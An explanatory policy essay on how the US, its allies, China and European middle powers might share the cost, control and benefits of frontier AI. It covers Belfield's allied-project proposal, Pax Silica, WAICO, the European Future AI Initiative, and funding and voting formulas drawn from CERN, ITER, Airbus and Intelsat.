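In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that the US government, its democratic allies and the leading Western AI companies train frontier models together. He ranks this allied project against a purely private one and a purely national one on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a hostile race and resistance to misuse, second to the national project on security, and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, and several depend on how much say the allies would get.

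### What other countries could bring

Money is probably the weakest reason to include allies. Belfield expected that, if past trends continued, a frontier training run would cost $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade, and its data centre about ten times as much. A company would risk its survival on such a project, whereas several governments could each borrow part of the cost. But private investors have kept paying, and the big American technology companies' spending plans for 2026 cover far more than one training cluster without relying on money from allied governments. The US government would need allied money only if investors became unwilling to keep paying, or if it wanted a project they wouldn't fund.

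Allies also hold much of the supply chain, including TSMC in Taiwan, ASML in the Netherlands, and essential suppliers in Japan and South Korea. Belfield adds British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. But at present the United States can buy nearly all of this. Suppliers gain a place in the project only if they can credibly threaten to withhold what they sell, and Belfield doubts that East Asian suppliers can, because they rely on American protection against China. Still, even a partial refusal would slow an American project relative to a Chinese one, so the United States has some reason to keep its suppliers content.

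Sharing might also keep customers from leaving. *Tug-of-War*, an analysis from August 2026, tracks American firms' use of Chinese models on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models. The Chinese models' share of the text processed rose from about 11% before February to over 30%, with a peak of 46%. The analysis links this rise to the ban on Fable 5, but the ban can explain only part of it, because the comparison starts four months before the ban and the Chinese models cost 60 to 90% less than their top American equivalents. American suppliers did lose at least one customer because of the ban, the start-up Lindy, which moved all its traffic to China's DeepSeek. Foreign governments have more to fear from another ban than American firms do, and a believable guarantee of access might keep them as customers.

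Partners could also make an American project safer. Belfield thinks that allies would insist on seeing evidence and discussing risky decisions, and that one leader would find it harder to misuse AI in secret. He contrasts this with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs with money that the US government hid from Congress and even from the vice president. But this check would mainly benefit American citizens and the rest of the world, and a president who wants to act without constraint would see it as a drawback.

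Belfield also argues that a joint project could reassure China. The project would have to tell its members when a training run would start, how long it would last and how much compute it would use, and it could share some of this with Beijing. No single government could easily use the project to plan a surprise attack. However, the project would also put almost every source of advanced chips behind one side, and Belfield counts the resulting lead as an advantage. Beijing might well find a larger and richer opponent more alarming, however open it was. The US and China can also reassure each other without an allied project, through the AI dialogue they announced in September 2026, which The Business Times' *Waico* treats as a pragmatic effort to put guardrails on their rivalry.

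Consent to safety rules is probably the most valuable thing other countries could offer. If another country trains a dangerous system, or lets one be stolen, the leader may suffer too. Belfield would let countries import the best chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation. This relies on the threat of exclusion, but a leader could also reward countries for accepting the rules.

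### Sharing benefits and sharing power

*Sharing the AI Windfall* explains how such rewards could serve American interests. The United States might give allies monitored access to private frontier models if they stopped dangerous systems from spreading. It might also give rivals AI tools for defence if they halted their riskiest AI development. That would secure the American lead and give developers more time to test their systems.

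The proposal distinguishes benefit sharing, which leaves the balance of power between giver and receiver roughly as it was, from power sharing, which makes the receiver considerably stronger relative to the giver. If the United States let Kenyan hospitals use a diagnostic model on American servers, it would be sharing benefits. It would be sharing power if it gave Kenya an unmonitored copy of the best general-purpose model, or a binding vote on when to train the next one. The line is blurry because even money shifts the balance of power if the sum is very large and the giver can't take it back.

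A leader can keep an offer on the safe side of this line in many ways. It can share a model built for one task, or one that is one to three generations old. It can limit the model's speed, monitor users and keep the ability to cut off their access. But each control also makes the offer less valuable, as the threat of withdrawal did for B and C in the earlier example. Older models are also less attractive if Chinese open-weight models are only about half a year behind, as Barczentewicz estimated, because countries can then already download something close to last year's American frontier. An older model becomes a better offer if American companies keep their strongest systems from the public, as with Mythos 5.

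Benefits alone are unlikely to persuade a country to make a large concession. If the United States asked China to stop developing its most advanced AI, China would be giving up capability in exchange for promises that the United States could later break. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests making the promises more credible by moving in small, reversible steps, by having Congress ratify a treaty, or by leaving valuable assets with a third party, which would hand them over if the United States broke its word. These measures may stop working once one country is so far ahead that breaking a promise would hardly hurt it. A leader that wants others to trust its offer would therefore have to share power before it gets that far ahead.

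### Reasons to refuse

Each partner in a shared AI project adds people and buildings that must be secured against theft, and anyone who copies a model's weights has the model for good. Belfield cites Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee with British citizenship who spied on the Manhattan Project for the Soviet Union. Belfield would therefore keep the data centres in the United States and put American security agencies in charge of them. But he also says that in 2024 no AI company had security good enough to reliably stop cybercrime gangs or disloyal employees, so an allied project with government protection might be safer than the private projects it replaced.

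The simplest defence is to keep a model's weights on central servers and let people in member countries send requests to it. This makes theft harder but doesn't prevent imitation. Business Standard reports that American officials and companies accuse China of large-scale distillation, which means using one model's answers to train another. Beijing rejects the accusation. Remote access also leaves members as dependent as Anthropic's customers were in June.

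Belfield proposes a compromise in which the project sends the model weights to licensed companies or agencies in each country. He compares this to a central plant that supplies enriched uranium to many power stations, with inspectors to check that nobody diverts it. The comparison is imperfect because inspectors can measure how much uranium is missing, whereas a thief can copy the weights and leave the original in place. Local copies would protect members from losing access, unless the licence came with a remote off switch.

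Sharing decisions could slow the project down. If every member had to agree, any one of them could block a decision, and under majority voting the allies could outvote the United States. Belfield expects Washington to avoid both problems by keeping the final say and consulting its partners, who could complain or leave. This would keep decisions fast, but it weakens his argument about safety, since partners without a vote are a weaker check on a reckless leader. Their threat to leave also matters less once the leader has what it needs from them. Britain and Canada gave the Manhattan Project research and scientists, but the United States kept them out of its decisions and denied them the bomb after the war.

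The F-35 fighter programme gave allies clearer terms, sorting them into three tiers by how much they paid. Higher tiers got more of the technology, earlier access and better chances to bid for contracts. The United States still led the programme and got the greatest military benefit. Belfield thinks an AI partnership could work similarly, though he notes that the F-35 became notorious for delays and overspending.

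The concern about losing military advantage is harder to answer. A leading country could share only defensive tools, but a tool that can find software flaws to repair can also find flaws to attack. Leading countries do sometimes share even their most powerful weapons. For example, British nuclear submarines carry American Trident missiles. But Britain is one unusually close ally that has long shared intelligence with the United States, so this is weak evidence of what the United States would share with a coalition of twenty or thirty countries.

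Sales avoid most of these problems and suit the companies that own the models. The leader would prefer a pool only when it wants something that ordinary customers won't promise, such as lasting safety rules or an end to their own frontier projects. Even then, it can try attaching conditions to its sales before giving other countries a vote.

### What Washington offers

Pax Silica covers minerals, energy, chips and advanced manufacturing. It began in December 2025 with seven signatories according to *Tug-of-War*, or eleven according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed*, and had 24 by August 2026. Its varied membership includes Argentina, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Britain (The National, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, 2026). The EU said it joined for more secure supply chains and new opportunities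 for European business (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

Pax Silica's members have pledged to pursue joint research, coordinate manufacturing and invest in infrastructure, according to Philippine Daily Mirror's *U.S. Launches Pax Silica Initiative to Secure Global AI Supply Chains*. But the framework is non-binding, as Reuters reports in Prothom Alo's *US to tell dozens of partner countries to pick sides*. It therefore can't oblige anyone to pay, and it can't give members a vote that Washington has to respect. The main benefit Reuters mentions is access to shared investment opportunities. Some of those investments could pool money, but the declaration only coordinates what members do.

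The group also aims to give trusted partners access to the "full stack" of AI technology (quoted in Carnegie Endowment, 2026). When Carnegie's analysis appeared in March, this promise came with no licensing requirements. Three months later, the order on Fable 5 cut off members' citizens along with everyone else's.

In June 2026, 35 governments also signed the AI Opportunity Statement. Its subjects include cooperation on research, computing infrastructure, energy and minerals, according to Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China*. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that signatories commit to favouring pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI. This is close to the opposite of the bargain in *Sharing the AI Windfall*, in which Washington would reward countries for accepting safety rules. A government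 could favour growth and still control the few most dangerous systems, but the statement offers no reward for doing so.

The Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners* describes the three parts of the American AI Export Program that the White House presented at a summit in India in 2026. One would connect partner countries' leading AI companies to American technology. Another would finance purchases through the World Bank, the US Export-Import Bank and an American development lender. The third would send volunteers from a new "tech corps" within the Peace Corps to help governments use AI in public services.

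The programme could help countries that can't afford AI or lack the engineers to run it. Its cheaper loans help them buy a system but don't give them any control over it. Borrowers have a say in the World Bank because its capital comes from many countries, but this gives them no say in the American companies. The Atlantic Council warns that allies fear an American "kill switch" and may turn to domestic suppliers. It recommends combining American and allied technology, which would at least make America and its allies depend on each other.

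### What Beijing offers

China's main offer is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a Shanghai-based body created by a formal international agreement. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among those that signed on 16 July 2026. No G7 or EU member did. Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November, WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026).

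The stated purpose of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI is beneficial, safe and fair. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists wider access to AI technologies and services as another aim. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* describes help with national strategies, joint research and education, and the use of AI in industry and medicine.

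A poor country still can't tell from any of this what it would be entitled to. The official summary in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation but gives no voting rule, membership fee or budget. Such a body could pool money or computing power if its members agreed on each member's share. But in November the ministry was still talking about bringing WAICO into operation.

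China's official grants and loans already pay for AI projects in poorer countries, and AidData counts Ghana, Senegal, Cameroon and Kenya among the top recipients. Neither grants nor loans give the recipient a share in a common system, but the money may leave a country with data centres or trained engineers that it keeps even if its relations with China worsen.

| Offer | Who takes part | Obligations | Money | Votes | Does it pool anything? |
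|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica | 24 signatories by August 2026 | Non-binding pledges on research, manufacturing and investment | Shared investment opportunities | None that bind Washington | Not in itself, though joint investments might |
| American AI Export Program | Foreign buyers and partner companies | Ordinary terms of purchase or credit | American and World Bank finance | None over the technology | No, it assists sales |
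| WAICO | 38 founding members by November 2026 | General cooperation on AI | No budget or fees in China's official summary | No rule in China's official summary | Not yet, though a treaty body could |
| Chinese official finance | At least 77 recipient countries | Repayment of loans | Grants and loans from China | None over the lender | No, it is aid and lending |

### Washington's warning and Beijing's reply

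The US government now wants countries to choose between the two groups. The State Department has said publicly that countries "can't be trusted partners in Pax Silica" while taking a substantive part in initiatives that promote a competing vision. Its draft letter to partners calls signing Pax Silica "a commitment". According to Reuters, the United States hopes to deny China the resources it needs to build the most sophisticated AI.

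Washington reasonably worries that a country working closely with both sides could pass restricted chips or knowledge to China. But membership of WAICO is a poor measure of that risk. *Tug-of-War* points out that Pax Silica deals with physical supplies while WAICO deals with standards, training and regulation, so a country can join both without formal contradiction. Export checks would address the risk more directly. In its warning, Washington also asks partners to give up an alternative without giving them any binding right to American technology, which makes joining Pax Silica less attractive.

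Beijing presents WAICO as an answer to poorer countries' demands for a say in AI. At its launch, President Xi Jinping called it a response to the call of the Global South, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*. In the same speech, he said that AI should be a symphony of international cooperation instead of one country's solo effort, as quoted in La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*. China's embassy in Washington has said that China and the United States should use their strengths instead of guarding against each other, that "AI should not be owned by major countries," and that politicising technology will hold back AI everywhere.

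China's open-weight models partly support these claims, since anyone can run them without Beijing's permission. But China also restricts access to what it controls when that serves its interests. Reuters reports that China has used its near-monopolies over critical minerals to retaliate in the tariff war, and that it is considering limits on foreign access to some of its leading AI models. If China imposed these limits, WAICO's members would have no known right to an exemption. They could keep the models they had already downloaded, but so could countries that hadn't joined.

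## Can countries outside the United States and China build frontier AI together?

Countries that don't want to depend on the United States or China could try to build a frontier system together, and some could afford to. The European Union's economy produces roughly $20 trillion a year, so spending $100 billion a year on AI would be about 0.5% of its output. But the European governments that have begun pooling resources have offered far less, and they have directed their new joint laboratory to focus on something other than today's largest models.

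### The Oxford blueprint

In their November 2025 blueprint, Abecassis and colleagues argue that a group of "AI bridge powers" (much the same as middle powers) could produce frontier models within a few years. They don't list the members. Most of the infrastructure they describe is European, though their team includes people from Canada, South Korea and India. Membership matters because a group without Japan and South Korea, for example, would lose essential chip suppliers.

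For computing, the blueprint relies on public supercomputers such as Jupiter in Germany, which has 24,000 AI chips, and on five "gigafactories", very large data centres that would each have at least 100,000 AI chips by 2027. Jupiter was already running when the blueprint was written, but the gigafactories, which would supply most of the chips, existed only as plans. The EU now expects them to operate by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026). The blueprint also assumes that American companies will keep selling chips to the group.

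The members would share the cost of pre-training, in which a model learns general patterns from large amounts of text and other data. Each country's companies and agencies would then adapt the shared model to their own languages and purposes in post-training. But sharing pre-training saves less than it once did, because developers now also use large amounts of compute in post-training to teach models to reason.

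Abecassis and colleagues suggest a few core sites linked to data centres in other member countries. They point to a French-British project on federated learning, in which each centre trains on its own data and shares only the changes to the model. Countries could then contribute without handing over sensitive records. But the chips in a large training run must constantly exchange results, and connections between countries are much slower than those inside one building. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that concentrated computing would still perform somewhat better, so one or two countries would probably host most of the machines.

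Pooling data would help less, since most of what developers use is already public. The costly part is expert labelling, such as paying doctors to write and grade medical answers, and members could share that cost. To bring researchers home, the blueprint relies on good salaries and a responsible mission. It cites Meta as a company that had plenty of chips and data but struggled because it lacked leading researchers. Yet Meta can pay researchers more than almost any government can, so good salaries may not be enough.

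### One model or a whole programme?

The blueprint's cost projections start from estimates for 2025 and apply historical growth rates of 2.4 times a year for the leading training run and 1.9 times a year for the hardware in the leading cluster.

| Projected cost | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
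| Leading compute cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

These numbers are very uncertain. Abecassis and colleagues took their starting figures from Epoch AI and repeat its warning that the method has significant limitations. They also mention that Anthropic's chief executive expected training runs costing $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026, at least four times their own projection for that year.

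Even if the projections are right, they cover only one training run and one cluster. Staying at the frontier also requires paying for failed experiments, researchers and the next cluster. Brookings expects five American companies to spend over $700 billion on capital projects in 2026. That averages over $140 billion each, about 25 times the blueprint's price for a leading cluster. Much of that money buys machines to serve customers, so a pool wouldn't need to match it. But a pool that needed only a tenth of one company's average would still have to find about $14 billion every year, not counting salaries.

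The blueprint acknowledges that a frontier programme costs much more than a single model, and that probably no bridge power could sustain one alone. It claims that a group could, but this is harder to judge because it gives no annual budget. Costs are also rising fast. Abecassis and colleagues expected American companies to spend over $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, so the total has more than doubled in a year, though the two figures may not cover the same companies. If governments took two years to negotiate a treaty, a leading training run would cost nearly six times as much at the end as at the start, at the blueprint's growth rate.

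### The European Future AI Initiative

On 2 December 2026, seven EU countries (Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland) launched a smaller joint project, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), with the European Commission. They plan a non-profit research laboratory that would combine public computing power with private support, according to the French presidency's press release *Europe Launches EFAI* (Élysée, 2026).

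The plan would create two legal bodies. The states would first form a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a structure EU members can use to run digital projects together. It would collect the computing time that governments and the EU provide. The consortium would then be a shareholder in the laboratory, a non-profit European company that hires the researchers, picks the projects and divides the computing time among them. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* adds that other states can join the consortium, and that an advisory committee of scientists and entrepreneurs will help choose the laboratory's leaders and write the rules for allocating public computing time.

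Neither body existed at the launch. The founders still had to settle how many hours each country would provide, on which machines, and who could use the resulting models. The organisers plan to name more contributors when operations begin in the second quarter of 2027. Until the governments agree on their shares, EFAI is still mostly a plan for pooling resources.

The founders value the first phase at more than €1 billion. Private partners have pledged about €800 million of this over five years, or €160 million a year. They include AMD, an American chip designer, and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German retail group Schwarz. The pledge combines money, computing time and help from engineers. Libnanews notes that the founders haven't published how much of it the laboratory will receive in cash, which it needs to pay researchers.

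The governments' main contribution would be 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years, where a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour. This promise is weaker than the private pledge because the Élysée describes the countries as "planning" to provide the hours, and Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży*, a Polish report on the launch, says they are still analysing whether they can. The Commission has promised to speed up approval of the consortium and the allocation of computing time, which could save months but adds no money.

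### What 100 million GPU-hours would buy

The 100 million GPU-hours a year that EFAI would get is equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously. That is a lot for European public research. In December 2025, OpenEuroLLM (2025), a European project building open language models, announced a grant of just over 10 million GPU-hours across four public supercomputers. EFAI would get about ten times as much every year. It would use roughly half of Jupiter's yearly capacity, which climate scientists and other researchers also want.

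This is very little by the standards of frontier AI. The blueprint projects that a leading cluster will cost $5.7 billion in 2026. If each chip costs about $30,000, including its share of servers and networking, that would buy about 190,000 chips. EFAI's 11,400 chips would be 6% of that number.

The comparison depends heavily on the type of chip. Some European supercomputers use Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, which does roughly a third of the work of an H100. If all the hours were on A100s, they would equal about 3,600 H100s, or 2% of the cluster. If they were all on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which do more than twice the work of an H100, they would equal about 26,000, or 14%. But real frontier clusters also contain newer chips, so the higher figure overstates EFAI's relative computing power.

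Comparing costs leads to a similar conclusion. At a rental price of $2 to $3 per chip-hour, EFAI's yearly allotment would be worth $200 million to $300 million. That is less than the cost of one training run on the scale of Grok 4's, and only about a tenth of the cost of the leading run projected for 2027.

A company can also draw on many clusters. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies own 71% of the world's AI compute. Using Stanford HAI's estimate of the total, that works out to an average of about 2.4 million H100-equivalents each. EFAI would have about half a percent of that average. Its computing hours would also be less useful if they were spread over several countries' machines, since the largest experiments need thousands of chips in one place at the same time.

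### Why the laboratory is looking for new methods

EFAI's founders have therefore chosen research that they could plausibly have enough resources to do. They want the laboratory to study world models, new ways for machines to learn, simulation, and tools that speed up science. A world model predicts how a scene will change after an action, such as where a box will land if a robot arm pushes it. Researchers can test many ideas in these areas on hundreds or thousands of chips before anyone has to pay for a very large run.

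The Élysée also argues that this research takes too long to pay off for venture capital and needs more computing power and engineering than a university can provide. That is a good case for public money, and it doesn't depend on beating American companies at what they already do.

The plan may have become more modest over the year. In March, MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* called what appears to be the same project the European *Frontier* AI initiative. Its early priorities included systems that carry out tasks by themselves, the area where the leading companies are competing hardest. By December, "Future" had replaced "Frontier" in the name, and the press release said the project would go beyond large language models.

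The laboratory's founders favour open science, so American and Chinese companies could read about any breakthrough and apply it with a hundred times more chips. Europe would get the credit and perhaps some good start-ups, but could still end up buying the finished product from abroad. Keeping some results for members would reduce this risk but would make the laboratory less attractive to researchers who want to publish.

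### Shared supercomputers and gigafactories

The EU already shares computing power through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), which pools EU and national money for supercomputers. The 19 "AI factories" it supports around these machines give companies and researchers computing time and technical help. In April it opened a €25 million call for proposals to coordinate the factories' resources and services, according to EuroHPC JU (2026).

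Even the smallest gigafactory permitted by the EU would have more than twice as many chips as EFAI would have running at any one time. The original plan of February 2025 was for a €20 billion fund to support four sites with about 100,000 chips each, Science|Business reported. The call that the EU opened in July 2026 is for up to seven sites, most of them smaller. Four would have 25,000 to 75,000 chips each and three would have 40,000 to 100,000, according to Antena 3's *UE a lansat finanțarea de 30 de miliarde de euro*, a Romanian report that draws on Politico.

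EU and national budgets would together provide up to €10 billion, according to *EU launches tender for up to 7 AI gigafactories* (Avcioglu, 2026). This public money can cover no more than 35% of the total investment, and investors would provide the rest. A smaller site could receive up to €1 billion in public money and a larger one up to €2 billion.

Most of this money is still uncertain. The Commission has set aside €1 billion and wants another €4 billion from the EU's next long-term budget, which governments are still negotiating. National governments must at least match the EU's share by committing to buy computing time. By the end of July, 18 of the 27 members had promised a total of about €3 billion, according to Antena 3's *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI*. France, Denmark, Poland and Czechia each offered €100 million for a smaller site. The EU would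 contribute up to €500 million to such a site, according to eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories*, so each of those countries would need more money or partners to claim the full amount.

| Contribution | Amount | Form | How firm is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EFAI's private partners | About €800 million over five years | Cash, computing time and engineering, in unknown proportions | Pledged |
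| EFAI's member states | 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years | Time on public machines | Under consideration |
| Gigafactories, EU budget | €1 billion, perhaps €4 billion more | Cash | The first part is set aside, the rest awaits the next budget |
| Gigafactories, national governments | About €3 billion | Advance purchases of computing time | Pledged by 18 states |
| Gigafactories, investors | At least €20 billion | Private investment | Hoped for |

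If everything went as planned, the programme would be worth over €30 billion, or about $35 billion. The blueprint projects more than half that amount for a single leading cluster in 2028, the year the gigafactories should open, whereas the EU would split the total among up to seven sites. Companies would run the sites, and start-ups, manufacturers, universities and public agencies would compete for time on them. A joint frontier project would need to reserve most of one or two large sites, leaving less for the businesses the programme is supposed to help.

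Politicians and industry representatives have questioned whether the gigafactories will have enough customers. A European Commission official replied that demand already takes up the full capacity of the existing machines. Critics also object that the sites will run on American chips, and the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm. The Commission hopes that predictable demand from the gigafactories will, in the long run, help Europe design and eventually make its own AI processors, but that wouldn't protect the first generation of sites from an American chip embargo.

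### Match the frontier, follow it or try something else

European leaders and companies disagree about whether to compete at the frontier. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, has called leaving frontier models to the United States and China "a fundamental mistake". He argues that the owner of a closed model sets its price, its permitted uses and how long each version stays available. He compares this to the internet, where Europe now pays American cloud and software providers more than €260 billion a year. Jarek Kutylowski of the German translation company DeepL says that software firms now spend part of their budgets on AI models instead of engineers' salaries, and that this money leaves Europe if the models are American. *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports both arguments.

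Both men sell AI and would benefit from public support for European models, but they could still be right about who sets the terms. Their remedy differs from pooling because, if Mistral reached the frontier, Poland and Portugal would be customers of a French company, with no more right to its models than they now have to Anthropic's. The plan to develop computing capacity that Mistral and ASML announced at the December summit, reported in HotNews.ro's *„Urgența” situației cu care se confruntă europenii*, was likewise between two companies.

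Countries could spend less by staying a few months behind the frontier. Governments could adapt other developers' open-weight models, or train their own with methods that others have already paid to test. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that DeepSeek and Mistral have come fairly close to the frontier for much less than the leaders spent, but they reject this approach as a long-term strategy. Some open models have licences that forbid military use, and governments may stop developers from releasing the most dangerous ones. An economy that always uses second-best systems also works less efficiently, and its AI suppliers earn less to invest in the next model.

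The argument about future releases is the strongest of these, particularly since Beijing is reportedly considering limits on foreign access to some Chinese models. But it applies mainly to countries that download models, and much less to a pool that trains its own. The efficiency argument depends on how far open models lag, and the blueprint is inconsistent about this. It gives a lag of three months for certain capabilities in one place and more than six months in another, and it doesn't estimate what either would cost an economy.

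Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has argued that Europe will gain more from using frontier AI than from building it. At the December summit, she accepted that Europe had fallen behind in large models but said that its engineering knowledge and specialised industrial data would be an advantage as AI moves into the physical world. RTVE's *Europa reivindica su papel en la inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, said Europe should stop lamenting its position and look to the next frontier. EFAI is based on the same thinking. Europe could gain a lot from this approach if world models or some other new method overtakes today's systems. Otherwise, European factories may run excellent AI applications but depend on models built elsewhere.

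Abecassis and colleagues want to combine many small exploratory projects with a few very large training runs. They also think bridge powers could fill a gap in the market for reliable AI for hospitals, banks and other demanding customers. The mix of small projects and large runs makes sense as research policy, but it still requires paying for the large runs.

### Do half-measures fail?

Leicht thinks that a country seeking real independence has to compete directly, using methods that already work. In his view, even rich companies see no business case for coming second, and he notes that xAI is now renting its computing capacity to Anthropic. Governments would therefore have to pay for a frontier model as they pay for defence, without expecting a profit. A criticism he had made of the EU by six months before EFAI's launch could also be made of EFAI. He said the EU was underfunding speculative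 research that would produce results only after American superintelligence was in use.

In the blueprint, Abecassis and colleagues argue that a joint project would be worthwhile even if it never reached the frontier, because it would still attract researchers, produce good datasets and train engineers. But they also say that only frontier-level systems would make the members less vulnerable, so they largely agree with Leicht on security.

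Whether half-measures fail depends on the danger a country wants to guard against. A model six months behind the leader's would protect a country fairly well against a cut-off like the one in June 2026, when customers got by with slightly older models, but poorly if the leader's AI gave it a decisive military advantage. If today's methods stop improving, as Leicht accepts they might, governments that had spent $100 billion a year copying them would regret it much more than governments that had put €1 billion into alternatives.

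EFAI could also be a first step, because seven governments with a working consortium can add money and members faster than if they had to start from nothing. But a laboratory built for open research would need much tighter security and a different kind of staff before it could train a frontier model. *‘Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution’, 59 tech leaders warn* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that European technology leaders are calling for a dedicated AI budget and warning that whatever the EU leaves out of its next budget won't exist before 2035.

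Leicht is unsure that his project could work, and says readers may take his essay either as a plan or as proof that the idea is hopeless. He expects Washington to pressure members through trade and security, and to tempt them away one at a time, for example by offering one country large data centres and an exemption from export controls. He therefore doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join. He wants members to commit most of their money, talent and infrastructure at the start, in a way they can't easily reverse. Governments have been reluctant to make such commitments even for small sums. In March the Dutch government, later one of EFAI's founders, said that its budget had no room for the gigafactories and that it didn't want to commit to reserving a large amount of computing time in advance.

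## How can the cost and control of a joint project be divided?

Every joint project, including the European Future AI Initiative, has to settle who pays, who votes, who wins the contracts and who can use the result. Each question can have a different answer. For example, a country could pay according to its income but have an equal vote.

### One bill, three formulas

Suppose three countries, Large, Middle and Small, run a joint AI laboratory that costs $10 billion a year. Their national incomes are $7 trillion, $2.5 trillion and $0.5 trillion. Middle is highly digitised, so it uses 40% of the laboratory's computing time, compared with 48% for Large and 12% for Small. The table assumes each country's vote share equals its cost share.

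| Rule | Large pays | Middle pays | Small pays | Who can pass an ordinary decision (over half the votes)? | Who can pass a major decision (two-thirds)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $3.3 billion (0.05% of income) | $3.3 billion (0.13%) | $3.3 billion (0.67%) | Any two | Any two |
| By income | $7 billion (0.1%) | $2.5 billion (0.1%) | $0.5 billion (0.1%) | Large alone | Large alone |
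| By use | $4.8 billion (0.07%) | $4 billion (0.16%) | $1.2 billion (0.24%) | Any two | Large and Middle together |

If all countries pay equal shares, Small pays fourteen times as large a proportion of its income as Large does. Paying in proportion to income is easier on Small, but it gives Large 70% of the votes, enough to decide everything alone. Under the use-based rule, Small has a quarter of Large's votes but equal power over ordinary decisions, because any two countries make a majority. Small has no power over major decisions, which need two-thirds of the votes, because its 12% is too small to bring either partner up to that threshold. A country should therefore consider which majorities its votes could complete, as well as how many votes it has.

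If every decision also needed the consent of two of the three countries, Large would need a partner even under the income rule, and Small could be that partner with only its 5%.

Another advantage of charging by use is that a meter records how much countries use a system, whereas they can lie about how much they value it. But a country with few computers will use little and get few votes, even if the project's decisions affect it greatly.

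### CERN, ITER and Airbus

Four international projects, including ITER and Intelsat, have used versions of these rules. ITER is an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, and Intelsat was an organisation that ran communications satellites.

| Project | Who paid? | Who voted? | Who got the contracts? | Who could use the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | Members in proportion to national income, with Germany paying about a fifth | One vote per member | Mostly the lowest suitable bidder, with some help for firms from members that had won little | Everyone, through publication |
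| ITER | The EU about 45%, and China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States about 9% each, mostly in finished parts | All members had to agree on the most important matters, with votes weighted by contribution on others | Each member's own industry, for the parts it had promised | All members, for fusion research |
| Airbus, 1979 to 2001 | French and German partners 37.9% each, British 20% and Spanish 4.2%, with government loans for new aircraft | The partner companies | The partners themselves, roughly by share | Any airline that bought the aircraft |
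| Intelsat, 1964 | Members by expected use, with the United States paying 61% | The same percentages, with an extra hurdle for important decisions | The best bidder, with members' shares deciding between similar bids | Members, for a standard charge |

CERN's members vote as equals, but the largest contributors still have more influence because the others can't easily replace their money. In June 1994 Germany and Britain held up approval of the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's main machine, arguing that France and Switzerland would gain most from hosting it. The members approved it that December, after both hosts had agreed to pay extra. CERN also publishes its results, which works well for physics. A frontier AI project that did the same would give its model's weights to everyone, including people who might misuse them.

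Europe pays the largest share of ITER because it hosts the reactor. It won the site partly by offering Japan concessions, including some of Europe's own contracts, extra staff posts and money for fusion research in Japan. Members mostly contribute finished parts, so they spend the money at home and learn to make the parts themselves. But the central organisation can't easily move work from a slow supplier to a better one. Europe and South Korea each built sections of the reactor's vacuum vessel, and the edges of some delivered sections were too uneven to weld as planned. The reactor was originally due to start up in 2016, but under a 2024 plan, research will start in 2034. The cost has grown from about €5 billion to more than €20 billion. Dividing the work this way didn't cause all of the delay and extra cost, but an AI project could run into similar trouble if every member insisted on building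 its own piece of the training system.

Airbus began in 1970 as a partnership whose owners were also its suppliers. Each company earned money from selling parts to Airbus as well as from its share of the profits, so it had a reason to overcharge for parts and hide its real costs. The partners moved to a single company in 2001, but the old divisions persisted. In 2006 German and French sites using different versions of the same design software produced wiring that didn't fit the A380, which delayed the aircraft by about two years. Airbus still became Boeing's equal, so dividing work by nationality doesn't necessarily ruin a commercial project.

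### Intelsat's temporary bargain

Intelsat resembles frontier AI more than the other three, because it was a commercial service with strategic value and one country was far ahead. The Communications Satellite Act of 1962 provided for a private American company, COMSAT, to build a global satellite system with other countries. COMSAT (1978) dates its founding to 1 February 1963. Telephone companies and the general public each held half its shares, and the president appointed three of its fifteen directors.

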